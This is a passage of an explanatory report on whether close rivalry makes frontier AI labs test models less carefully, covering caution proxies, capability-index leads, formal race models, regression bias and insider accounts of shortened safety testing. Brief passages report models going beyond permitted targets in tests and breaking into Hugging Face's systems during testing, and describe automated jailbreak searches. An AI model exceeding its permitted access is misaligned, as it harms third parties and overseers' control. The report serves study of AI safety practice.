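# Does close competition make AI labs less careful about releases? Rival explanations and how to test them

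## The claim that close competition makes AI labs less careful

The companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. They also add safeguards, publish some of their findings, and sometimes delay the release or restrict who may use the model. Together, these practices can be called "release caution". Several visible signs of it have weakened in recent years, while the leading labs have often been close in capability. A common explanation is that the labs have become less careful because their rivals are so close.

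Many specialists worry that competition makes AI labs less careful. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the experts on average put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6%. But the definition the experts received already assumed a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Their ratings therefore show concern about such a race and provide very little evidence that competition makes labs less careful.

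The argument is that as a lab's lead shrinks, it has more to lose from each extra week of testing, while the faults that week would uncover stay the same. A lab that weighs the two therefore stops testing and releases sooner. Suppose a lab has finished training a model and could spend four more weeks testing it. With a five-month lead over its nearest rival, it would lose some revenue by waiting but still release first. If the lead were only three weeks, the rival might well release first and take customers, press attention and recruits. Formal race models express this reasoning in equations, and people often cite the 2025 press report of shortened safety testing at OpenAI as an example.

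Any step in this argument could be wrong. Customers may not switch over a difference of three weeks. Managers may misjudge their lead, since they cannot see the rival's next model. A close rival also gives customers somewhere to go after an accident, which gives labs a reason to be more careful.

### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders mostly can't see how careful labs are about releases. Researchers therefore have to rely on observable proxies, and factors other than caution affect every one of them.

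| Caution proxy | What it measures | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of safety testing | How long testers had the model before release | Automated tests that finish sooner; a model that differs little from the last one; disagreement about when testing began |
| Outside evaluators' access | Whether independent testers got the model early, for how long and how deeply | The evaluators' own staffing; security rules for unreleased models; agreements with governments |
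| Delay between finishing and releasing | How long the lab held back a usable model | A shortage of computing power to serve it; product work; marketing dates; vagueness about when a model is "finished" |
| Staged access | How few people could use the model at first, and for how long | Server capacity; favours to large customers; government requests |
| System card (the document in which a lab reports its safety tests of a model) | What the lab chose to disclose, and when | Disclosure laws; fear of lawsuits or of helping attackers; a decision to treat the release as a minor update |
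| Commitments in a safety framework (the lab's standing policy on dangerous capabilities) | What the lab has promised to test for, and what it will do if it finds it | New legal minimums; better knowledge of which threats matter; promises that the lab does not keep |

Even a simple count of outside testers can mislead researchers about how careful a lab is. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 and announced on launch day that the model ranked first. A researcher counting organisations with early access might treat this as a sign of care, but the test measured the model's capability, and the result was good advertising.

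Staged access is similarly ambiguous. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day and paying ChatGPT users were to get it over the following days. A delay of a few days could be meant to catch misuse early or to limit the load on the servers, and the dates alone don't distinguish the two. OpenAI also reported that in one test GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target it had permission to attack, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. A lab that trusts such a result has a reason unrelated to rivals for shortening the first stage.

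It is sometimes unclear whether a release counts as a new model that needs its own system card. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #172*, recalls complaining that Google's Gemini 3 DeepThink showed dramatic benchmark gains but came with no safety explanation. A lab can argue that the old documents cover DeepThink if it is the old model given more time to compute, but they don't cover it if the extra computation gives it new abilities. Disclosure has also declined in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a drop from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they make public. But a lab can publish less while testing just as much, and the index cannot distinguish this from a real loss of care.

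### How close the labs are

Competitive closeness is how small the capability gap is between a lab and its nearest rival at a given time. For the lab in front, that gap is its lead. No single benchmark can track the gap for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Once a benchmark saturates, the best models all score near the top, and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Epoch AI's own measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one number per model.

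The merging works through overlaps. Suppose models A and B take an easy test, and models B and C a hard one. B's two results show how much harder the second test is, and that puts A and C on one scale though they share no test. In the fitted model each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, each AI model has a capability C, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Epoch AI fits all these quantities together, requires at least four benchmark results per model, and sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluator METR.

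Dividing a lead in points by the yearly rise in the best score converts the lead into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. At the current rate, a lead of 1.2 points equals about a month. The table below applies both rates to the scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, at six releases that took or extended first place.

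| Date | Model in front | Best model of any rival lab | Lead (points) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 126.5 | GPT-4 (OpenAI), 126.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 (OpenAI), 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google), 135.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI), 150.0 | Grok 4 (xAI), 146.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI), 150.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
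| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), 155.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The lead has not shrunk steadily. It swings widely within a few months, and it was smaller in February 2024 than in April 2026. The time a model stays on top shows a clearer decline. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023 and that the next longest stay, o1's, lasted a little over three months. But a model's time on top also ends when its own lab replaces it, as OpenAI did three times between April and November 2025 while staying in front.

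Small leads are also hard to tell from ties. In June 2026 the 90% intervals for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) mostly overlapped. The order is reversed in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-4's reign, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. Scores change because the whole index is refitted as results come in. The September download has GPT-5.2 a quarter of a point above Gemini 3 Pro, while the rounded difference on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page is two points. The April 2026 lead is more certain because the two models' intervals do not overlap.

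Different indexes can disagree on the same day about how close the competition is. When Fable 5 came out, Artificial Analysis put it nearly five points ahead of any other lab's model on its scale, while Epoch AI's figures show a near tie. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of rival. Artificial Analysis compared Fable 5 with the standard GPT-5.5, which trails it by 3.8 points on Epoch AI's scale too, and not with GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap also depends on the skill measured. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 against 167 on software engineering alone. If the labs are competing for programmers, the software engineering gap may be the one that puts pressure on release dates.

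The index also calls for caution because developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Google DeepMind, one of the labs the index ranks, also funded and helped write the paper that sets out its method, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

As of late 2026, the top two models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly tied (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62 points, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind at 60. If close competition makes labs less careful, the pressure should now be near its maximum for at least two labs and probably three.

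### Other ways to get the same pattern

Close competition and weak caution can be correlated for several reasons. Suppose, for example, that a bakery's loaves start coming out underbaked at about the time a second bakery opens next door.

Perhaps a new railway station brought both the second bakery and a morning rush that leaves no time for proper baking. The station is then a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both competition and baking quality, so the two correlate although neither causes the other. Or perhaps the second bakery made the first one open an hour earlier, and the earlier opening ruined the loaves. Opening time is then a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to effect. Someone who compared only days with the same opening time would find no harm from competition, because that comparison leaves out the harm done by opening earlier. Or perhaps the second bakery could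 afford to open only because it skimped on baking time. In that case poor baking led to the competition, which is called *reverse causality*.

Four rival explanations of the labs' behaviour use this machinery:

- Labs now release smaller updates more often, so each release contains less that is new and needs less testing.
- Internal testing has become more efficient, and the same checks take fewer days.
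- Laws and official codes have changed what labs must test and publish, whatever their rivals do.
- Cutting care saves time, and the time saved is what brings a lagging lab level with the leader.

A causal diagram can show the original claim and all four rival explanations, with a point for each factor and an arrow for each direct influence. The disputed arrow runs from closeness to caution, and further arrows run from caution to each of the proxies. Efficient testing has its own arrow to the number of testing days, so that proxy can fall without any drop in caution. Law has arrows to caution and to the published documents, and perhaps to closeness too, if a rule delays the leader but not the follower. Release cadence, meaning how often a lab releases models, lies between closeness and caution, because a lab under pressure may release more often and give each model less time. Technical change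 has an arrow to cadence, since a lab that can improve a model cheaply will update it often even without a rival, and another to closeness, since it may help followers catch up. The last arrow goes from caution back to closeness. Such diagrams do not allow loops, so the analyst gives each point a date. Caution in spring then affects closeness in autumn, which affects caution the following spring.

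Release cadence is the hardest variable to handle. Holding it constant removes whatever part of competition's effect comes through faster releases, but if a study ignores it, technical change can produce a correlation that looks like the effect of competition. The best solution would be to adjust for technical change directly, but there is no agreed measure of how much easier it has become to update a model.

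### Why two trends always seem related

Even without any of these mechanisms, two quantities that both drift over time will correlate. Suppose the lead changes by an average of a per period and testing time by b, each with its own independent random noise, of variance p and q. Over n periods the correlation between the two is roughly

abV / √((a²V + p)(b²V + q)), where V = (n² − 1)/12.

V is the variance of the dates, and it grows with the square of n. As n increases, V soon outweighs the noise, so the correlation approaches 1 if the two series drift in the same direction and −1 if they drift in opposite directions. This happens even though nothing in the formula links the lead to testing.

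The figures below are invented. They show a lab whose lead and testing time both fall over six half-years.

| Half-year | Lead (months) | Change | Safety testing (days) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | | 70 | |
| 2 | 11 | −1 | 65 | −5 |
| 3 | 8 | −3 | 60 | −5 |
| 4 | 7 | −1 | 45 | −15 |
| 5 | 4 | −3 | 30 | −15 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 20 | −10 |

The lab's lead and its testing time correlate at 0.98, but their changes from one half-year to the next correlate at exactly zero. In the two half-years when the lead shrank by three months, testing fell by 5 days in one and 15 in the other. It fell by the same amounts when the lead shrank by only one month. The size of the drop in the lead therefore doesn't help predict how much testing the lab cut. Any other quantity that rose or fell steadily over the period, such as the lab's payroll, would have correlated with testing time about as well as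 the lead did.

Looking at changes is a better test than looking at levels, but it can miss a real effect. A lab might respond to a lost lead a year later, or to a general sense of being in a race rather than to each month's ranking. Measurement error also affects changes more than levels, and errors of a point or two in the index are as large as many of the changes being studied. The sample is also very small, with only five changes.

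One advantage of the real leads over the invented ones is that they rise as well as fall. OpenAI was about five months ahead in late April 2026 and level with Anthropic by 9 June. If the closeness of the competition affects how careful labs are, they should behave differently before and after a swing like that, provided that a lab can change its testing within seven weeks.

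## Race theory: caution and closeness determine each other

The expectation that a lab will test less after losing a five-month lead comes from formal models of technology races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that later papers on AI races often refer to. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount.

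The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

### How the lead limits the leader's safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning. If it is too careful, the second team will drop its own precautions and win instead.

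To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to go below s − Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or more simply s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

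If e = 0.5 and the two teams' capabilities are 2.0 and 1.7, the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team could win by choosing a safety below 0.3, but that would give it at most a 30% chance of success, and it can already expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. If only the second team's capability changes, to 1.9, the lead falls to 0.1. The leader can then choose a safety of only 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to undercut it, and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

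Under the scoring rule, caution also affects how close the race is. Any team that gives up 0.1 of safety gains 0.1 of score, so the gap narrows if the second team does this and widens if the leader does. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) has the same trade-off in a different form. In its model, two players gain knowledge partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. Each can use the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

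Because caution and closeness affect each other, the finished products can hide the race effect completely. In the example with capabilities of 2.0 and 1.7, the second team has to be ready with a safety level of 0.3, because otherwise the leader could add precautions and still win. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the scores are 2.0 − 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3, both 1.4. After the second team improves to 1.9, the scores are 2.0 − 0.2 and 1.9 − 0.1, both 1.8. An outsider who saw only the scores would record a tie both times and conclude that closeness had nothing to do with the doubled risk. Public indexes can rank only what labs choose to release, so they are closer to these scores than to the underlying capabilities.

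### What labs know about their rivals

The lead affects safety in this model only because the teams know how large it is. Armstrong and colleagues also solved two versions in which the teams don't know the size of the lead. In all three versions, each of the n teams has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety. The last column of the table uses two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2.

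| What each team knows | Chosen safety, up to a maximum of 1 | Effect of the lead on safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) | None | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | None | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | Safety falls as the lead shrinks | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability is more careful when that capability is high, because it is probably ahead. At any given capability, it is equally careful however close its nearest rival is.

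A researcher who studied the winners of such races would still find that those with smaller leads tend to be less cautious. A more capable winner chooses more safety and also tends to have a larger lead, since the lead is its capability minus the runner-up's. With the numbers used in the table, the winner's safety and lead have a correlation of 0.5, even though no team knows the lead and so none can react to it. The winner's capability is a confounder that is hard to control for, because the lead is partly calculated from it.

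Real labs are somewhere between the second and third rows because they can test their rivals' released models but not the ones still in training. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that competitors who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close may cut corners to win. A lab's caution could therefore change when it learns its true position, even if the gap has not changed.

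### The number of rivals and the size of the gap

Some models concern the number of firms racing. That number is separate from how close the firms are, because three labs can be level with each other or a year apart.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

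When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make development safer below the critical number, but they make it more dangerous above it. So if the labs' budgets grew over time while the gaps between them shrank, the budgets alone could have made the labs more careful or less careful.

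*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. If the loosest choice passes an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, looser restrictions give a player a stronger product and a better chance of winning the prize. A player who is stricter than the loosest rival can therefore relax a little and strengthen its product without raising the risk of catastrophe. As a result, all players are equally reckless in any stable outcome where they don't randomise their choices, even if some want the prize much more than others.

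In that model, two competitors are the worst case when the prize is small relative to the harm of a catastrophe. The benefit to a competitor of being slightly less careful is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. The benefit falls because a small reduction in care is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors.

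If Polborn's result holds, researchers would also find no correlation between leads and caution. A player's strength depends only on how loose its restrictions are, so players who copy their rivals' level of caution end up equally strong. The gap between them is zero whether they all settle on strict rules or on none.

### When a careful leader creates the tie

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong's about close competitors. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate between those extremes. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger usually grows as the gap widens.

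The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let g be the speed of safety research, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single hazard rate and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), always racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. Staying level with safety research is not.
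- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint remains an equilibrium and always racing does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Under pacing, the paper's term for the strategy of restraint, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may slow down or stop and let the other firm catch up. Once the two are level, they both wait for safety research and then advance at its speed. If they are already far beyond what safety research can handle, they race instead, because waiting would take too long.

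So in this model both firms may become careful when they are tied, whereas in Armstrong's a tie is the most dangerous point. The models differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other's progress and can respond. A leader can therefore slow down, expecting its rival to do the same after catching up.

The leader's restraint also produces the tie. In one of the paper's examples, the leader starts level with safety research at a capability of 0.20, and its rival starts at 0.10. The leader slows to half speed while the rival continues at full speed, and the gap closes after 0.2 units of time. The leader was careful before the two firms were close, but an observer who saw the gap disappear and then both firms hold back could easily conclude that closeness had made them careful.

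If the rival will never stop racing, the leader would earn less from the same slowdown than from racing at once (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit), so it races. Two industries with the same gap and danger can therefore behave in opposite ways because their firms expect different things of each other. In the low-danger range, firms that follow the racing equilibrium go at full speed at every gap, so closeness has no effect.

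Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L before deploying a model, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, firms stay restrained only if L is short enough. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams are safest when they have no information.

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), information plays a similar role when stopping is permanent. When danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If firms learn of a rival's decision too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic expressed much the same preference at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when both favoured a pause provided all their competitors paused too.

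In both of these models, restraint means slower development. Neither gives the firms a choice about how thoroughly to test a finished model.

### A calibrated race with fixed safety effort

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each lab puts into capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

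These figures are not evidence that competition reduces testing, because Gan holds every lab's safety effort at 5% of its computing power, both in the race and under the common rule. The labs choose only how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Of the two durations, only the 69 months is a result. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose the 50% research share that goes with it.

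In Gan's model, spending more on safety can lead labs to hurry more. When Gan imposes a safety share of 25% on every lab, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they can then devote to it. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the same safety share under a common rule lowers it to 4.1%.

Gan's labs are identical, so none has a lead when they race. But the payoffs can show how much a lead would matter. A lab has a probability p of winning a commercial prize worth three times its other stake in the industry. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^0.075, or about 1.08. The prize then makes arriving a month earlier worth

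0.075 × 3p(1 − p)/(3p + 1)

as a fraction of the lab's expected payoff. In a three-way tie, p is one third and the gain is 2.5%. A lab five months ahead of two level rivals, roughly OpenAI's lead in April 2026, would gain 2.4%. Even a lab a full year ahead would gain 2.1%, as would a lab a full year behind.

With these numbers, the pressure from the prize is strongest in a tie, consistent with the race claim, but a five-month lead reduces it by only about 3%. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in a few years of releases. The gap would matter much more if a small head start decided the winner. No one has measured how strongly a head start affects who wins the real contest, and Gan warns that the results might change if labs could observe who is ahead and by how much.

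Perfect closeness can even remove the pressure, because a tie creates pressure only when a lab can break it. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule.

One lab's restraint can change its rivals' behaviour. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when a firm can credibly commit to caution. But Gan finds that a small slowdown can make rivals speed up if the prize is small enough relative to the labs' other stakes. Either way, each lab's caution depends partly on what the others do, so three labs don't provide three independent observations.

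### How the two arrows distort an estimate

A lab that is less cautious can gain time by testing for fewer weeks, moving researchers and computing power to capability work, or releasing a model before its safeguards are ready.

Moving computing power from safety to capability research may save little time. In Gan's calibration, a lab that moved its whole 5% safety share would finish in about 17.5 months instead of 18. Testing time could matter more. Each month of testing delays a release by a month if nothing else is holding it up, or by half a month if half of the testing runs alongside other work that the release has to wait for anyway.

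Two equations are enough to show what this does to a statistical study. Let C be a lab's caution, measured in months of testing, and let G be the front lab's lead over its nearest rival, also in months:

C = bG + u

G = dC + v

The coefficient b is the race effect, which the study is meant to estimate. If b is positive, caution falls as the lead shrinks. The coefficient d is the effect of caution on the lead. The term u covers everything else that affects caution, such as a change of management, and v covers everything else that affects the lead, such as a technical breakthrough. We assume that u and v are independent.

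Substituting each equation into the other gives

C = (bv + u)/(1 − bd) and G = (v + du)/(1 − bd).

A simple regression of caution on the lead divides their covariance by the variance of the lead. The factor 1 − bd cancels, and with enough data the regression returns

(b·var(v) + d·var(u)) / (var(v) + d²·var(u)).

This equals b only if d is zero, u never varies, or b equals 1/d. In general, the result is a weighted average of b, the effect the study is meant to measure, and 1/d, the reciprocal of the reverse effect. The weight on b is larger when most changes in the lead have causes other than caution.

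The sign of d depends on whose caution the study measures. A follower that cuts testing moves faster and narrows the gap, so less caution goes with a smaller lead and d is positive. If the leader cuts testing, its lead grows and d is negative.

Suppose first that the study measures followers and that closeness has no effect on them, so b = 0. Let d = 0.5 and let u and v have equal variances. The regression returns (0 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4, because some followers tested less for reasons unrelated to the lead and caught up as a result. The study would report that labs cut 0.4 months of testing for each month the lead shrinks, although no lab reacted to the lead.

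Now suppose the study measures leaders and the race effect is real, with b = 0.4 and d = −0.5. The regression returns (0.4 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = −0.08. These leaders cut testing when a rival comes close. But when they cut it for any other reason, they pull further ahead, so light testing is also associated with large leads. The two patterns almost cancel, and the study finds no race effect, or a slight one in the wrong direction.

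The same formula gives the other two combinations:

| Whose caution the study measures | True race effect, b | Effect of caution on the lead, d | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower's | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The follower's | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| The leader's | 0 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| The leader's | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.08 |

Collecting more releases of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around 0.40 or −0.08, making the wrong answer look more certain.

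Separating leaders from followers helps. If the race effect, b, is the same for both groups and d has the same size but opposite signs, the average of their two estimates is 0 when there is no effect and 0.32 when the true effect is 0.4. But leaders and followers may well react differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that people who fell behind in a laboratory race game took more risks. If following labs do the same, b is negative for them, and a true effect of −0.4 with d = 0.5 produces an estimate of only 0.08.

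Labs also change places quickly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, so the sign of d can flip for the same lab within weeks. A study that labels each lab a leader or a follower for a whole year will mix the two biases.

Measuring the lead before the lab decides how much to test removes only part of the problem. A lab whose managers have always cared little about testing probably tested lightly last year too, which helped determine its position this year. The study would still attribute the effect of the lab's habits to the lead.

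The most useful evidence would be a change in the lead that didn't result from any lab's caution, such as a technical breakthrough that a rival would have made regardless of how much testing it did. Such changes belong to v. If a study used only these changes, the terms in var(u) would drop out of the formula, leaving b.

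## Accounts from inside the labs: shorter testing and the reasons given

A regression can show that a lab shortened its tests, but not why it did. The people who run the tests sometimes know the reason, and since 2024 some have talked to reporters.

The best-known account is Cristina Criddle's Financial Times article of April 2025, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told her that it had become less thorough. They said that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, a reasoning model then about to be released, were getting less than a week. They attributed the change to "competitive pressures", when OpenAI was racing Meta, Google and xAI.

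One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test of o3 would have missed any fault that took as long to find.

OpenAI did not dispute the shorter schedules. It said its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The two sides therefore disagree about why testing time fell and whether the testing got worse as a result.

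OpenAI had compressed its testing schedule before. Three people told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that safety staff felt pressed to hurry through testing GPT-4o in spring 2024 to meet a May launch date set by company leaders. The tests were the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new procedure for catching catastrophic risks. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and the company sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began.

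A representative of the testing team confirmed the single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said the company would allow more time in future. Eleven months after that launch, some testers of o3 had less than a week.

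The people quoted about GPT-4o described pressure from a launch date, and none of them blamed a rival. A company can set itself an ambitious date even if it has no competitors.

### Accounts from 2026

By July 2026 the complaint had spread among outside evaluators. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers were getting days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often shared one connection to it with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. Tests had also become more expensive to build. One evaluation company wanted to test models on undisclosed software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. So part of the strain on testers came from the work getting harder, which would have happened even if the labs had given them as much time as before.

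In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic described a different worry in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. But the labs had not released these models, so the sources were describing restraint so far and a fear that it would not last. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

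That August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying its Astra model because hackers might use it to overwhelm defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra about a month later. Two months before the delay, OpenAI and Anthropic had been almost level on Epoch AI's index, and the race claim predicts that labs are least willing to delay a release when they are that close.

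Models can also cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, argued afterwards that outside testing should begin while a model is still in training. If labs follow that advice, the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it will be a weaker measure of their caution than it was in 2023.

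### Which tests a better process can shorten

OpenAI's explanation is plausible for much of the work. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes one evaluation of more than 100 hacking challenges, each attempted 16 times, and another of 350 questions about virology experiments. The attempts don't depend on each other's results, so a lab with enough processors can run them all at once. Software can also do most of the grading.

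Adding processors also shortens automated attacks on a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around those safeguards. That search would take about 29 days on 1,000 processors and about three days on 10,000. OpenAI also trained a model, GPT-Red, to invent new attacks, and described its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release.

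A lab can also start testing earlier. OpenAI ran automated tests on o3 throughout its training and repeated them on the versions it was considering for launch. Counting only the days after training ended would miss most of that effort. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said it was building automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, alongside expert-led "deep dives".

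Some models need less testing because they differ little from their predecessors. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk incremental improvement and relied partly on its earlier assessment of GPT-5. METR is an independent evaluator and had no sales to lose by asking for a full new study, so its choice is good evidence that building on old results can be reasonable.

Other tests still take calendar time, however many processors a lab has:

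- **Trials with human subjects.** To learn how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, researchers have to recruit people and wait while they work. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer questions about laboratory protocols, and compared o3 with them. It can reuse their scores for the next model. It cannot reuse a trial of what people achieve with a model's help, because the new model may help them more.
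- **Skilled attempts to draw out capabilities.** Testers write software, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. They see where it fails, change the scaffold and try again. METR could not put a confident upper limit on what OpenAI's o1-preview could do. Small changes to the scaffold had raised its performance substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable.
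- **Repeated fixes.** A lab that finds a jailbreak has to reproduce it, change the safeguards and test again, and the second repair cannot start until the first has failed. Despite all its automation, OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" finding weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and hardening the system, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

AI may come to shorten these too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI puts its agents' output at more than three days of research for every day its human researchers work. Agents that can do research can probably improve a scaffold, and they can work around the clock, but they can't make the volunteers in a trial learn faster.

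### A test period cut by 80%

The invented figures below show how a lab could test for far fewer days, run many more tests and still learn less about some dangers. For simplicity, the lab in this example does one kind of work at a time.

| Work | Days before | Amount before | Days after | Amount after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | 10 | 2,000 attempts | 1 | 20,000 attempts |
| Attacks on safeguards | 10 | 1,000 attempts | 2 | 50,000 attempts |
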